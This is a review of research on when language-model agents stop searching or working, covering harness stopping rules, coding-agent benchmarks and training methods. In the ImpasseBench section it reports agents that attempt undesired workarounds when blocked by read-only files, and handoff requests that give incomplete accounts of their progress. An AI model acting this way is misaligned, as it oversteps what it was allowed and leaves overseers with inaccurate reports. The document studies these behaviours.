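A careful agent might keep searching because it treats evidence as a requirement for answering. Telling the agents that they could answer from memory, however, barely changed the success of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55 percent of questions before seeing any real result.

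The budget prompt added the limit of eight actions, a counter, and a warning that an unanswered question would count as wrong. It raised every open model's success, but when a tool kept failing, the three smaller models waited until the last possible action to give 51 to 79 percent of their answers. Qwen3-32B answered earlier, around the sixth action, but its Δ of zero indicates that it was no more likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results.

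When told to stop after five useless results in a row and answer from memory, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B followed the rule in part. The other two open models answered early regardless of their judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on 200 questions, also followed the rule only in part, and answered on 56.5 percent of the questions where the tool always failed.

The price prompt kept the budget statement and offered one point for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for each call. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question and was right on 66.3 percent overall, compared with 61.1 percent under the enforced rule, although its stopping did not follow the evidence. The penalty may not have caused the improvement, because Haiku never ran with the budget statement alone. The price runs also fixed formatting problems that had spoiled 4 to 5 percent of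 the earlier runs, which could account for much of the difference.

To test whether agents judge each result correctly but then lose count, the team wrote the verdict and the running count into the conversation after every result and had the agent weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative, but Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 19.2 to 36.0 percent because it answered many questions early, regardless of the count.

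A reasoning mode, in which the model thinks at length before each action, raised the share of questions Qwen3-32B answered when the tool kept failing from 11 to 97 percent. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47 percent of questions before getting any real result. Its overall success rose, while Δ was +0.01, with a wide margin of error. The effect may depend on the model and the task, since Xie and colleagues found more over-search in complex reasoning models and deep research systems.

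Stopping in this experiment usually means guessing, which might explain some of the agents' reluctance to stop. So the team gave the open models a backup search tool that always worked but was described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95 percent of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73 percent. Llama 3.1 8B had switched on only 17 percent, and its success rate was 5 percent, compared with about 50 percent when the main tool worked. Since Llama could have switched tools instead of guessing, reluctance to guess can't explain why it stayed with the broken one.

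### Letting the harness end the search

Under the enforced rule, the harness prompts the agent for a verdict after every result and keeps the count itself. A "useful" verdict resets the count to zero. When the count reaches five, the harness removes the search tools for that turn, so the agent can only answer.

The rule's Δ is positive by construction, so the change in success is more informative. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points over the six schedules for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the tool kept failing, Haiku's share of correct answers rose from zero to 38 percent. When the tool recovered or never failed, the results ruled out a loss of more than 5 points in 18 of 20 comparisons.

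Stating the budget did about as well or better on success:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Budget stated | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Rule enforced | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Both | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

The difference appeared when Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions. The next table gives the average number of tool calls per question on a persistently failing tool.

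| Model | Budget stated, 8 actions | Budget stated, 16 actions | Rule enforced, 8 actions | Rule enforced, 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When the budget was stated, the three smaller models made roughly twice as many calls, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. The enforced rule stopped them at the same point as before. The rule therefore mainly saves calls, and it saves more when an agent is allowed more steps.

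These counts leave out the extra prompts about usefulness, three to five per question for most models. The harness can avoid these prompts by using a simple keyword search to find the verdict in the agent's own thoughts. This kept success within one point of its level under the enforced rule for three of the four open models. It did not work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote a verdict.

The verdicts must be informative but need not come from the model. Replacing them with random verdicts that were "useless" equally often reduced the smaller models' success by 1.1 to 2.9 points. A crude rule that marked a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the model's own verdicts, except when the useless paragraphs were on topic. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B answered 14 percent of the questions correctly with its own verdicts and 6 percent with the rule.

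The team had defined Δ after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so it repeated the main comparisons with the open models on 300 new questions. Δ again stayed below zero when the models had no help or were told the budget, and rose to between +0.30 and +0.35 under the enforced rule.

### Claude Sonnet 5's partial exception

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any help. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool kept failing. Most of its verdicts were missing, so the team couldn't compute Δ. Instead, they compared tools that had failed from the start with tools that had failed from the third result, looking at the same step in both cases. Sonnet 5 scored +0.12 on this comparison, with a 95 percent interval from +0.05 to +0.18.

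That figure can't be compared directly with the enforced rule's Δ because the two measures have different scales. On the comparison used for Sonnet 5, the open models scored +0.08 to +0.19 with the rule enforced and slightly below zero without help. Sonnet 5's score was therefore within the range of the open models that the harness was stopping.

Sonnet 5 still searched too long on many questions. The enforced rule took effect on 65 of the 100, and without it Sonnet 5 used up its whole budget on 29 of those 65. The rule raised its success on the failing tool from 40 to 51 percent. The gain over all six schedules was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues didn't test newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may be more reliable at using the evidence to decide when to stop.

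### The link to Wald's sequential test

Deciding when to give up on a tool resembles an older problem in statistics. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces it to the Second World War, when the US Navy was comparing two projectile designs. The standard method fixed the number of test firings in advance, say 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see much sooner which design was better. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald.

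*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) proposed deciding after every observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or collect another observation. In Coleman's version, another observation is worthwhile only if the information expected from it outweighs its cost.

For a search tool, the two hypotheses could be that it has failed and that it works. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a model calls a failed result useless 99 percent of the time and a real one 45 percent of the time. Each useless verdict then multiplies the odds of failure by 0.99/0.45, or 2.2. If failure and success are equally likely at the start and the verdicts are independent, the probability of failure rises as follows:

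| Useless verdicts in a row | Probability that the tool has failed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 98% |

A useful verdict multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.55, which divides them by 55. One useful result cancels about five useless ones and brings the probability back from 98 to 48 percent. This is roughly why the enforced rule resets its count after a useful result.

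Wald's method also sets the point at which to stop. If α is the acceptable chance of abandoning a working tool and β the acceptable chance of keeping a failed one, the test declares failure once the combined evidence favors it by a factor of about

(1 − β) / α

With α at 2 percent and β at 5 percent, the factor is 47.5. Four "useless" verdicts give 2.2⁴, or 23, and five give 52, so the test would stop after five. Zhang and colleagues chose five because it worked best on a separate set of 100 questions, rather than deriving it this way.

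The calculation shows the step the agents left out, which was combining their accurate observations to reach a decision. But the calculation overstates how certain a real agent could be, because several similar queries can fail for the same reason even when the tool works. A search agent also can't stop just because the tool seems to be working, since the agent may still lack the answer.

### Artificial failures and answers from memory

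The tools in this experiment either recovered within three failures or never recovered, which suits a rule that ends the search after five failures. In an additional test, the tool recovered after exactly five failures, just as the rule ended the search, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0 percent without the rule to 19.7 percent with it. A developer would have to set the limit based on how a real tool fails, and the right limit may differ between tools.

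Stopping also helps more when the agent's guess is more likely to be right. When the team repeated the experiment with true-or-false factual claims, where even a random guess is right half the time, the enforced rule raised the smaller models' success by 12.9 to 20.1 points, far more than on HotpotQA.

Guessing works much less well on hard research questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* tested six larger open models with a working search tool, and 77 to 94 percent of their search rounds added no new evidence. Long unproductive searches therefore also occur with larger models and working tools. But on the 366 questions where only some agents found a decisive document, those that didn't find one were right 2.2 percent of the time. The study describes much of their extra searching as rational, because they still lacked the answer. Stopping would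 have saved money but rarely produced a correct answer.

Abstaining may be better than guessing on such questions. The failing-source experiment counted unanswered questions as wrong, so its scoring rewarded guesses that Google's researchers would have considered unsupported. An agent that declined to answer after five useless results would have scored no better than one that searched to the end.

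### Useless results and insufficient context

A verdict of "useless" concerns the relevance of one passage, which is easier to judge than the sufficiency of a whole collection. Suppose an agent needs to find out when the director of *Parasite* was born, and its last five results were useless:

| What the agent found before that | Is the context sufficient? | Effect of the enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
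| Nothing | No | It guesses |
| The director's name | No | It guesses the birth date |
| The name and the birth date | Yes | It answers, five searches late |

The count is five in every row, so it can't distinguish an agent that has everything it needs from one that has nothing. The rule detects that a source has stopped helping, which is a reason to change the query, try another tool or stop.

*STARE* (2026) treats the last case as a sequential test too, in agents that answer questions about long videos. On average, these agents used 45 percent of their tokens after they had recorded enough evidence. An agent can't identify that point during a run, because doing so requires knowing the correct answer. It has to estimate whether another round could change its answer and whether that chance is worth the extra tokens.

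Counting useless results doesn't prevent premature stopping either. In the Django time-zone case, the agent stopped because the MySQL code, a useful result, looked like enough.

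## Coding agents that continue after they have enough evidence

In the failing-source experiment, most agents judged useless results correctly and kept searching anyway. Coding agents have more than one such judgement to make, and each depends on different evidence:

| Question for the agent | Main evidence | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do I know enough to edit the code? | The code it has read, and code it may not have read | Write the patch |
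| Is there an obstacle I can't remove? | Error messages | Report it and ask for help |
| Is the work done? | Test results and the patch itself | Submit |

Studies from October and November 2026 tested how agents respond to obstacles and to finished patches. Agents often kept working long after the evidence was available. The studies offer only indirect evidence about whether agents know enough to edit.

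### Repair tasks with an obstacle

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents*, present ImpasseBench, which takes 102 solvable repair tasks and adds one of twelve faults to the agent's working environment. The right response depends on the fault:

| Kind of fault | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting obstacle (six faults) | The source files are read-only | Report what outside help is needed |
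| Limit on testing (three faults) | The test files are unreadable | Finish the patch and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault (two faults) | The connection fails twice, then works | Try again |
| No bug (one case) | The reported bug is already fixed | Check this and report it |

As in the failing-source experiment, an agent does badly if it always gives up at once or never gives up.

For each lasting obstacle, a fixed rule marks the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that it needs help. The rule multiplies three values, each either 0 or 1:

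Sufficient(t) = F(t) × D(t) × R(t)

F(t) is 1 if the expected failure has occurred often enough by step t. D(t) is 1 if the agent has seen evidence of the cause, and R(t) is 1 if it has tried any repair that the rule requires. If the system administrator owns the source files, the evidence is sufficient once the system has refused an edit and the agent has either seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. For a missing software package, the agent must also have tried to install it. For a lost connection, it must have seen three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two.

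Eight models produced 19,371 trajectories, each limited to 80 steps. When the obstacle was a lasting one, 98.6 percent of runs collected enough evidence, on average at about step 7.5. The agents then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0 percent of runs continued until they hit the limit. The agents could have ended honestly at any time by marking their work as unverified.

The high rate of sufficient evidence is partly a result of the design, since any agent that tries to edit a read-only file gets an error message. The rule also records only what appeared in the context, and nobody asked the agents whether they thought they were stuck, so the main experiment can't separate agents that missed the obstacle from agents that recognized it and carried on. Some of the extra calls may also have been reasonable, since meeting the rule doesn't prove that repair is impossible. For a read-only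 disk, a single error message counts as sufficient evidence, and a careful engineer might check a few more things before stopping, though dozens of further calls are harder to justify.

### A tool for asking a human

The team repeated every run with a tool for handing the problem to a human and an instruction to use it for lasting obstacles. The agents collected the evidence just as early, but the average number of calls they made afterward fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. Some agents had also attempted undesired workarounds after they had enough evidence, and they did so less often with the tool.

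The models differed widely:

| Model | Tasks solved with no fault | Calls after sufficient evidence, no tool | Hit the limit, no tool | Hit the limit, with tool | Asked for help, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
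| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

Skill at repairing code doesn't explain the pattern. The weakest model on ordinary tasks, Qwen3-Coder 30B, almost never hit the limit because it usually ended the run itself and marked the work as unverified. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved more ordinary tasks but hit the limit in nine out of ten blocked runs. Most of these models could stop, since they did so once they had the tool and the instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether the tool or the instruction mattered more.

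The tool also led to some premature handoffs. In each of 816 runs with the tool, the connection failed twice and then recovered. In ten of those runs, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with another model, the agent asked for help and submitted no patch. The first error in all ten came from the file editor. The same two models also got their first error from the file editor in 14 other runs, but kept working. All 14 runs produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the tests.

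A handoff is more useful if it includes what the agent has already done. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of the agents' requests for help. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had made and tested.

### Reminders from the harness

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the new tool, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues tried reminding it of the evidence. Their harness checked the tool results for patterns, such as a refused edit, administrator ownership and a refused permission change on the same file. When it found one, it added a message listing the observations and prompting the model to consider what it could still do. The harness also supplied a partly completed request for help. The message contained no new facts about the obstacle.

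The test used 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model always had a tool for asking a human for help, and reminders raised its handoff rate from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. After a handoff, a script removed the obstacle and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. The share of tasks it solved rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. Its success rate barely changed on tasks without a fault.

The results for individual faults support the idea that the reminders caused the change. When the source files were not writable, handoffs rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. The harness never sent reminders about lost connections, and handoffs for that fault went from 62 to 59. Having the evidence somewhere in a long context was evidently not enough to make this model act on it. The team did not test the reminder and the partly completed request separately, so the model may have responded to the summary of the evidence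 or to the easier way of asking for help.

### Working on after the patch is correct

To find out when an agent could have stopped, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. If F is the step with the first correct patch and S is the last step of the run, then

Termination lag = S − F

Share of the run after the first correct patch = (S − F) / S

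An agent that writes a correct patch at step 10 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 40 steps, or 80 percent of the run. In the main experiments, the median share for solved tasks was between 35 and 60 percent:

| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved | Median share of steps after the first correct patch | Runs that broke a correct patch and ended unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 43.8% | 35% | 1% |
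| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 22.3% | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 56.0% | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 48.0% | 54% | 8% |

The last column is a share of the runs that reached a correct patch at some point. Two commercial models showed a similar lag on SWE-bench Verified, with medians of 54 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36 percent for GPT-6 Luna. Agents spent 48 to 63 percent of the later steps checking the patch and 15 to 29 percent exploring the code further.

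Much of this work could be sensible. The agent can't see the hidden tests, so it doesn't know that its patch is correct, and even one test run after a correct edit adds to the lag. The measure shows how much work an agent could save if it knew when its patch was correct, which is more than it could save with the evidence it has.

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines what coding agents do after they see their own tests pass, using about 6,000 runs by eight open models. With the simple mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B saw its tests pass in 60 percent of runs. In those runs, it then issued an average of 18 more commands, which accounted for 42 percent of the runs' cost. In at least 80 percent of those runs, it submitted the same patch it had when the tests passed.

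### What stopping rules save

A rule that only ends a run early can't affect the steps before that point, so Yang and colleagues could apply such rules to recorded runs and test the patch each rule would have submitted. One rule stops at the first passing test, and a stricter one waits until the tests have passed twice on the same patch.

| Agent | Rule | Cost saved | Change in share of tasks solved |
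|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | Two passes | 23% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | One pass | 60% | −5.4 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | Two passes | 54% | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | One pass | 19% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | Two passes | 14% | +0.9 points |

The first row comes from a repeat test on 386 new runs. Yang and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to two points, but the −1.0 result was too uncertain to rule out a loss of more than two points. Neither rule helps with models whose runs rarely include a recognized test pass. The stricter rule never took effect in 230 Qwen3-Coder runs.

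The effect of a rule on the share of tasks solved is

ΔQ = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs in which the rule takes effect. Among those runs, u is the share in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and δ is the share of those changes that repair a faulty patch minus the share that break a correct one. For the stricter rule in SWE-agent, the loss is 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 percentage points.

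In mini-SWE-agent, δ was almost the same (0.07), but the same model later changed its patch in only 10 percent of the stopped runs, so stopping early did little harm. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18. Its later edits broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping it early raised the share of tasks it solved.

Some of the continued work was worthwhile. After a test first passed, 24 SWE-agent runs went from a faulty patch to a correct one by the end, while three went from correct to faulty. Passing tests are weak evidence that the work is done. Even when Qwen3.6-27B ran the file that contained the hidden tests, 28 percent of its patches were wrong when a test first passed.

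Yang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.6-27B directly, at the first passing test, whether it would submit the patch now. It said yes in 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases, but when it continued, its patch was already correct 61 to 72 percent of the time. This self-reflection step hardly changed the cost. The model mostly issued its next test command instead of answering, so the low figure may reflect habit more than a considered judgement. Using a fresh copy of the model as a judge, shown only the issue, the patch and the test result, saved 14.0 percent of the cost. Stopping after two passing tests saved 20.8 percent on the same runs, with the same small loss.

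### Predicting failure from the early steps

A stopping rule with perfect hindsight could have saved 75 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's cost in mini-SWE-agent. About half of that saving would come from stopping at the first correct patch, and the rest from abandoning runs that never succeed. In practice, an agent or its harness would have to recognize those unsuccessful runs early.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 147,002 recorded runs with four combinations of model and agent software. Many tasks had several attempts, so the paper could compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. It calculated the AUC (0.50 means guessing) only from these pairs.

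After 20,000 tokens, the AUC was about 0.50. In the largest of the four collections, 87.5 percent of the runs had run a test by then and 32.8 percent had edited code. The AUC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23 percent of runs were still going.

A predictor can look much better than this if it is scored across different tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues built one that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same task. Its AUC was 0.97 across all tasks because its scores separated hard tasks from easy ones. Within a task, its AUC was 0.50 because it gave every attempt the same score, so it couldn't be used to pick out the attempts that were going wrong.

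They then simulated a rule that abandons the lowest-scoring half of runs after 20,000 tokens and starts again, with a limit of 75,000 tokens in total. Under this rule, SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 solved 20.7 percent of tasks, compared with 28.7 percent when every run continued, and used slightly more tokens. Compared with 216 of the 224 restart policies they tried, continuing every run solved more tasks without using more tokens, or used fewer tokens without solving fewer tasks. A new attempt has fewer tokens left and has to find the relevant code again.

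The predictors used counts of actions, numerical summaries of the opening text, and a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A stronger model that read the whole record might do better, and nobody asked the agents to assess their progress. Still, the result shows that running tests and making edits early are weak evidence that an attempt will succeed.

### Knowing enough to edit

An agent may start editing too early and still keep checking a patch that is already correct, so long runs after the evidence is sufficient don't show that agents read too much before they edit. Tool results can show that a patch works or that a disk is read-only, but the context may contain no sign that the agent still needs to read another file. In Qin and Xie's pilot, GPT-5.5 often stopped before it had reached a needed file, with most of its tool calls unused.

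Cim and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder's first edit to the source code was already correct in 82 percent of the SWE-bench Verified runs that ever reached a correct patch. Only about 44 percent of all runs reached one, so the first edit was correct in roughly 36 percent of all runs. The same calculation gives between 16 and 41 percent across the four main settings. When the first edit was correct, the agent evidently knew enough by the time it began to edit, though it may have known enough many steps earlier. In the other runs, it may have lacked context or misunderstood what it had.

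Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these explanations in *PAUSE*. They restarted 223 failed Qwen3-Coder runs from shortly before the first source edit, which typically came 60 percent of the way through. Some agents received a repair plan from another model, which saw only the issue and the record up to that point and could not open any files.

| What the agent received | Failed runs it then solved |
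|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% |
| A plan from a separate call to the same model | 5.4% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

In about a third of the failures, the collected material was probably enough for a stronger model to plan a working fix. These agents did not mainly need more searching. *ContextBench* similarly found that agents do not use some of the needed code they have seen. When fresh agents received the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans but none of the earlier context, they solved 81 of the tasks, compared with 79 for the resumed agents. However, GPT-5.6 Sol may have remembered some of these public projects, and the agents could read more code after receiving the plan. The other two thirds of the failures could be due to missing context, a poor plan or a poor edit.

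The results differ on longer tasks. *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 403 moments when Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was about to edit. Each task was to upgrade a project from one version to the next, which requires many changes. On average, 58.5 percent of the text the agent needed was not in its context, and 73.4 percent of the text in its context was unneeded. The paper counts text as needed if it is required to finish the task from that moment, so the agent may have had time to read some of it before a later edit.

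An agent's own edits can also make its context insufficient. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent changes a function that loads settings so that the function raises an error when a setting is missing. The copy the agent read earlier is now out of date. The agent has also never read the function that starts the server, which calls the changed function and must now handle the error. Across the 403 moments, 72.3 percent of the unneeded material was text that the agent's own edits had made obsolete. On a task with many edits, an agent would have to check its context again after each change, even if it had enough before the first one.

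## Training models to stop and giving the decision to a separate judge

Several remedies described so far leave the model unchanged and work around its judgement. These include the harness rule that ends a search after five useless results, the safety margin on completeness estimates, and the probes that read a model's activations. Since late 2025, researchers have also trained models to decide when to stop, or moved the decision to a second model or to ordinary software. They have tried these methods on medical interviews, mathematics, factual questions and data lookups, but not on coding agents.

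### Pairs of conversations that differ in one question

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decide when to end a medical interview. They started with simulated interviews in which one model played the doctor and another the patient. After every answer, Llama 3.1 8B tried 50 times to name the illness from the conversation so far. The share of correct attempts measures how close the conversation is to containing enough information for that model to diagnose the patient.

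The team looked for conversations in which a single answer raised this share by at least 50 percentage points, and labeled the conversation up to that answer "terminate". They then removed the last question, had GPT-4o write replacements until the share fell below 30 percent, and labeled the altered conversation "continue". GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each decision, and the model learned to give a reason before deciding.

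The pair below is invented but follows this recipe. The patient has had a panic attack.

| | Original conversation | Altered conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Known before the last question | Chest pain and a racing heart | Chest pain and a racing heart |
| Learned from the last question | Attacks start suddenly, with a fear of dying, and pass within 20 minutes | Nobody in the family has asthma |
| Correct diagnoses | 80% | 20% |
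| Label | Terminate | Continue |
| Reason | The sudden fear and short duration suggest a panic attack | Heart trouble is still just as likely |

In ordinary training data, a model can learn to decide when to stop by counting turns, because longer conversations usually contain more information. The two conversations in a pair have the same number of turns, but only one contains enough information, so a rule that only counts turns will be wrong about one of them. To judge both correctly, the model has to use what the last answer adds.

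A model trained on the pairs could still learn another shortcut, stopping whenever the last answer is informative, which would mean judging relevance rather than sufficiency. The team partly guarded against this by adding earlier, unfinished parts of conversations labelled "continue", which made up about 59 percent of the final 4,780 examples.

In three example conversations, a model with ordinary fine-tuning became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever it contained. The CaRT model, which was trained on pairs, became much more likely to stop at the points where diagnoses improved sharply. On held-out cases, CaRT also led to more correct diagnoses than a rule of always asking a fixed number of questions, when conversations had the same average length. The untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning had little or no advantage over that rule. On skin diseases,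 which were not the focus of the training data, both did worse than the rule, while CaRT still did better than it, by a smaller margin.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could label 51 held-out pairs correctly, where guessing would score 50 percent. Separately, they trained a probe on each model's activations and tested it on 31 of these conversations.

| Model | Correct labels | Correct labels from the probe |
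|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7% | 18 of 31 |
| Trained on pairs without reasons | 84.9% | 20 of 31 |
| Trained on pairs with reasons | 66.3% | 24 of 31 |

Adding the reasons made the model's own labels much less accurate. The team suggests that the version without reasons had fitted its training data too closely, and cites as evidence the better probe result for the version with reasons. But that result comes from only four conversations and could be due to chance. The evidence for training on pairs is stronger than the evidence for adding reasons.

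For mathematics, the team trained a separate model to decide when a chain of reasoning had gone far enough. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, this model got more answers right with fewer tokens than the untrained model or a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The training pairs for mathematics were less well matched. Removing one step seldom changed the outcome, so the team cut longer stretches. This made the "continue" version shorter, so the model could again learn from length.

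CaRT also leaves the search unchanged. In the medical tests, another model asked all the questions, and CaRT only chose when to end the interview.

### A judge that lists what is missing

A verdict of "not enough" gives an agent no direction for its next search. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate judge to return either "sufficient" or a list of gaps. Each gap names a target, such as a person, and the missing fact about it. Software adds the gap descriptions to the original question to make the next search query. Another model picks useful sentences from the results and adds them to the collected evidence, which the judge then reads. The loop ends when the judge returns "sufficient" or after four searches.

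One test question was to name the person Fredric Rieders had testified against, described as having killed as many as 60 patients and received three consecutive life terms. The judge first listed this person's identity as missing, and the search returned Michael Swango. The judge then listed the length of Swango's sentence as missing. The next search confirmed the life terms, and the judge returned "sufficient".

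To make training examples, the team ran the system with an untrained judge and saved the collected text after each search. They told GPT-4o-mini to label each collection as sufficient or insufficient and list what was missing, using only the collected text. They discarded examples where the label clearly conflicted with the benchmark's record of which pages were needed. This left 2,804 examples, about half of them labeled sufficient. Because the examples came from real searches, they included the repetition and irrelevant text a judge would see in use.

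The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA. SIM-RAG is an earlier method in which a critic accepts or rejects a draft answer.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| S2G-RAG | 43.3% |
| S2G-RAG with gaps described in free text | 41.5% |
| S2G-RAG with an untrained judge | 39.2% |
| SIM-RAG | 32.7% |
| S2G-RAG without a judge | 27.5% |

An untrained judge with the same output format added 11.7 of the judge's 15.8 points, and training added the other 4.1. The experiment doesn't show how much the list of gaps adds to a yes-or-no verdict, because removing the judge removed both. SIM-RAG comes closest to a system with only a verdict, but it also lacks the sentence picker, which was worth 3.8 points by itself. S2G-RAG beat SIM-RAG by only 1.3 points on TriviaQA, where one page often contains the answer and a list of gaps should help less.

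The judge was cautious, accepting an insufficient collection in 6.44 percent of cases and rejecting a sufficient one in 31.60 percent. Both figures appear to be shares of all the cases tested. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the test counted a collection as sufficient if the search had returned every needed page, even if the sentence picker then dropped the needed sentence from a page.

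A correct verdict didn't always lead to a correct answer. One question asked for a national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The judge correctly rejected the collection as incomplete every time, but its lists led the search to the wrong village and then to a local hunting club. The system had no option to abstain, so it had to answer after the fourth search and named the wrong district.

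### Why rewarding only the answer makes search a habit

Many search agents learn through reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward after five searches as after one. Training then favors searching, because an extra search sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one and is never penalized. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent trained this way searched in nearly every attempt by training step 50. The share of searches it made after it already had sufficient evidence kept rising and approached 50 percent.

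When every search carried a fixed penalty, the agent stopped searching even when it needed to, and training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed list of questions that need no search would go out of date as the agent improves. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300.

SAAS therefore sets the price separately for each question, using the agent's current ability. The agent makes four attempts without search and four with it:

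- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs 0.05 points.
- If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, only extra searches cost 0.05 points. Extra means beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

The price applies only to fully correct answers. For a question that requires search, the reward is

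R = F1 − 0.05 × max(0, N − N_min)   if the answer is fully correct

R = F1   otherwise

Here F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, N is the number of searches, and N_min is the smallest number in a correct attempt. Suppose the four attempts with search turn out as follows:

| Searches | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, with no overlap | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | 1.00 |
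| 3 | Correct | 0.95 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.85 |

Stopping after one search earns no points, so the agent gains only by skipping unnecessary searches. A lucky guess can distort the scoring. If the first attempt had guessed correctly, N_min would be 1, and the more careful attempts would lose points for checking.

Tang and colleagues also began penalizing searches only after accuracy stopped improving. Penalizing them from the start lowered the smallest model's final accuracy from 45.8 to 40.9 percent. The next table compares SAAS with training that rewarded only answers, with results averaged over seven sets of questions.

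| Model | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, answers only | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

SAAS cut searches by 43 to 67 percent with a small average loss in accuracy. The loss was larger on some questions that combine several facts. On HotpotQA, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 57.6 to 53.6 percent as its searches fell from 3.02 to 0.96 per question, so some of the searches it skipped were probably necessary.

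In the final tests, SAAS lowered the share of redundant searches from 15.4 to 6.3 percent for the 7B model. A search counted as redundant here if the model's own answer to the query agreed with the search results. The 50 percent seen during training is based on a different definition, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

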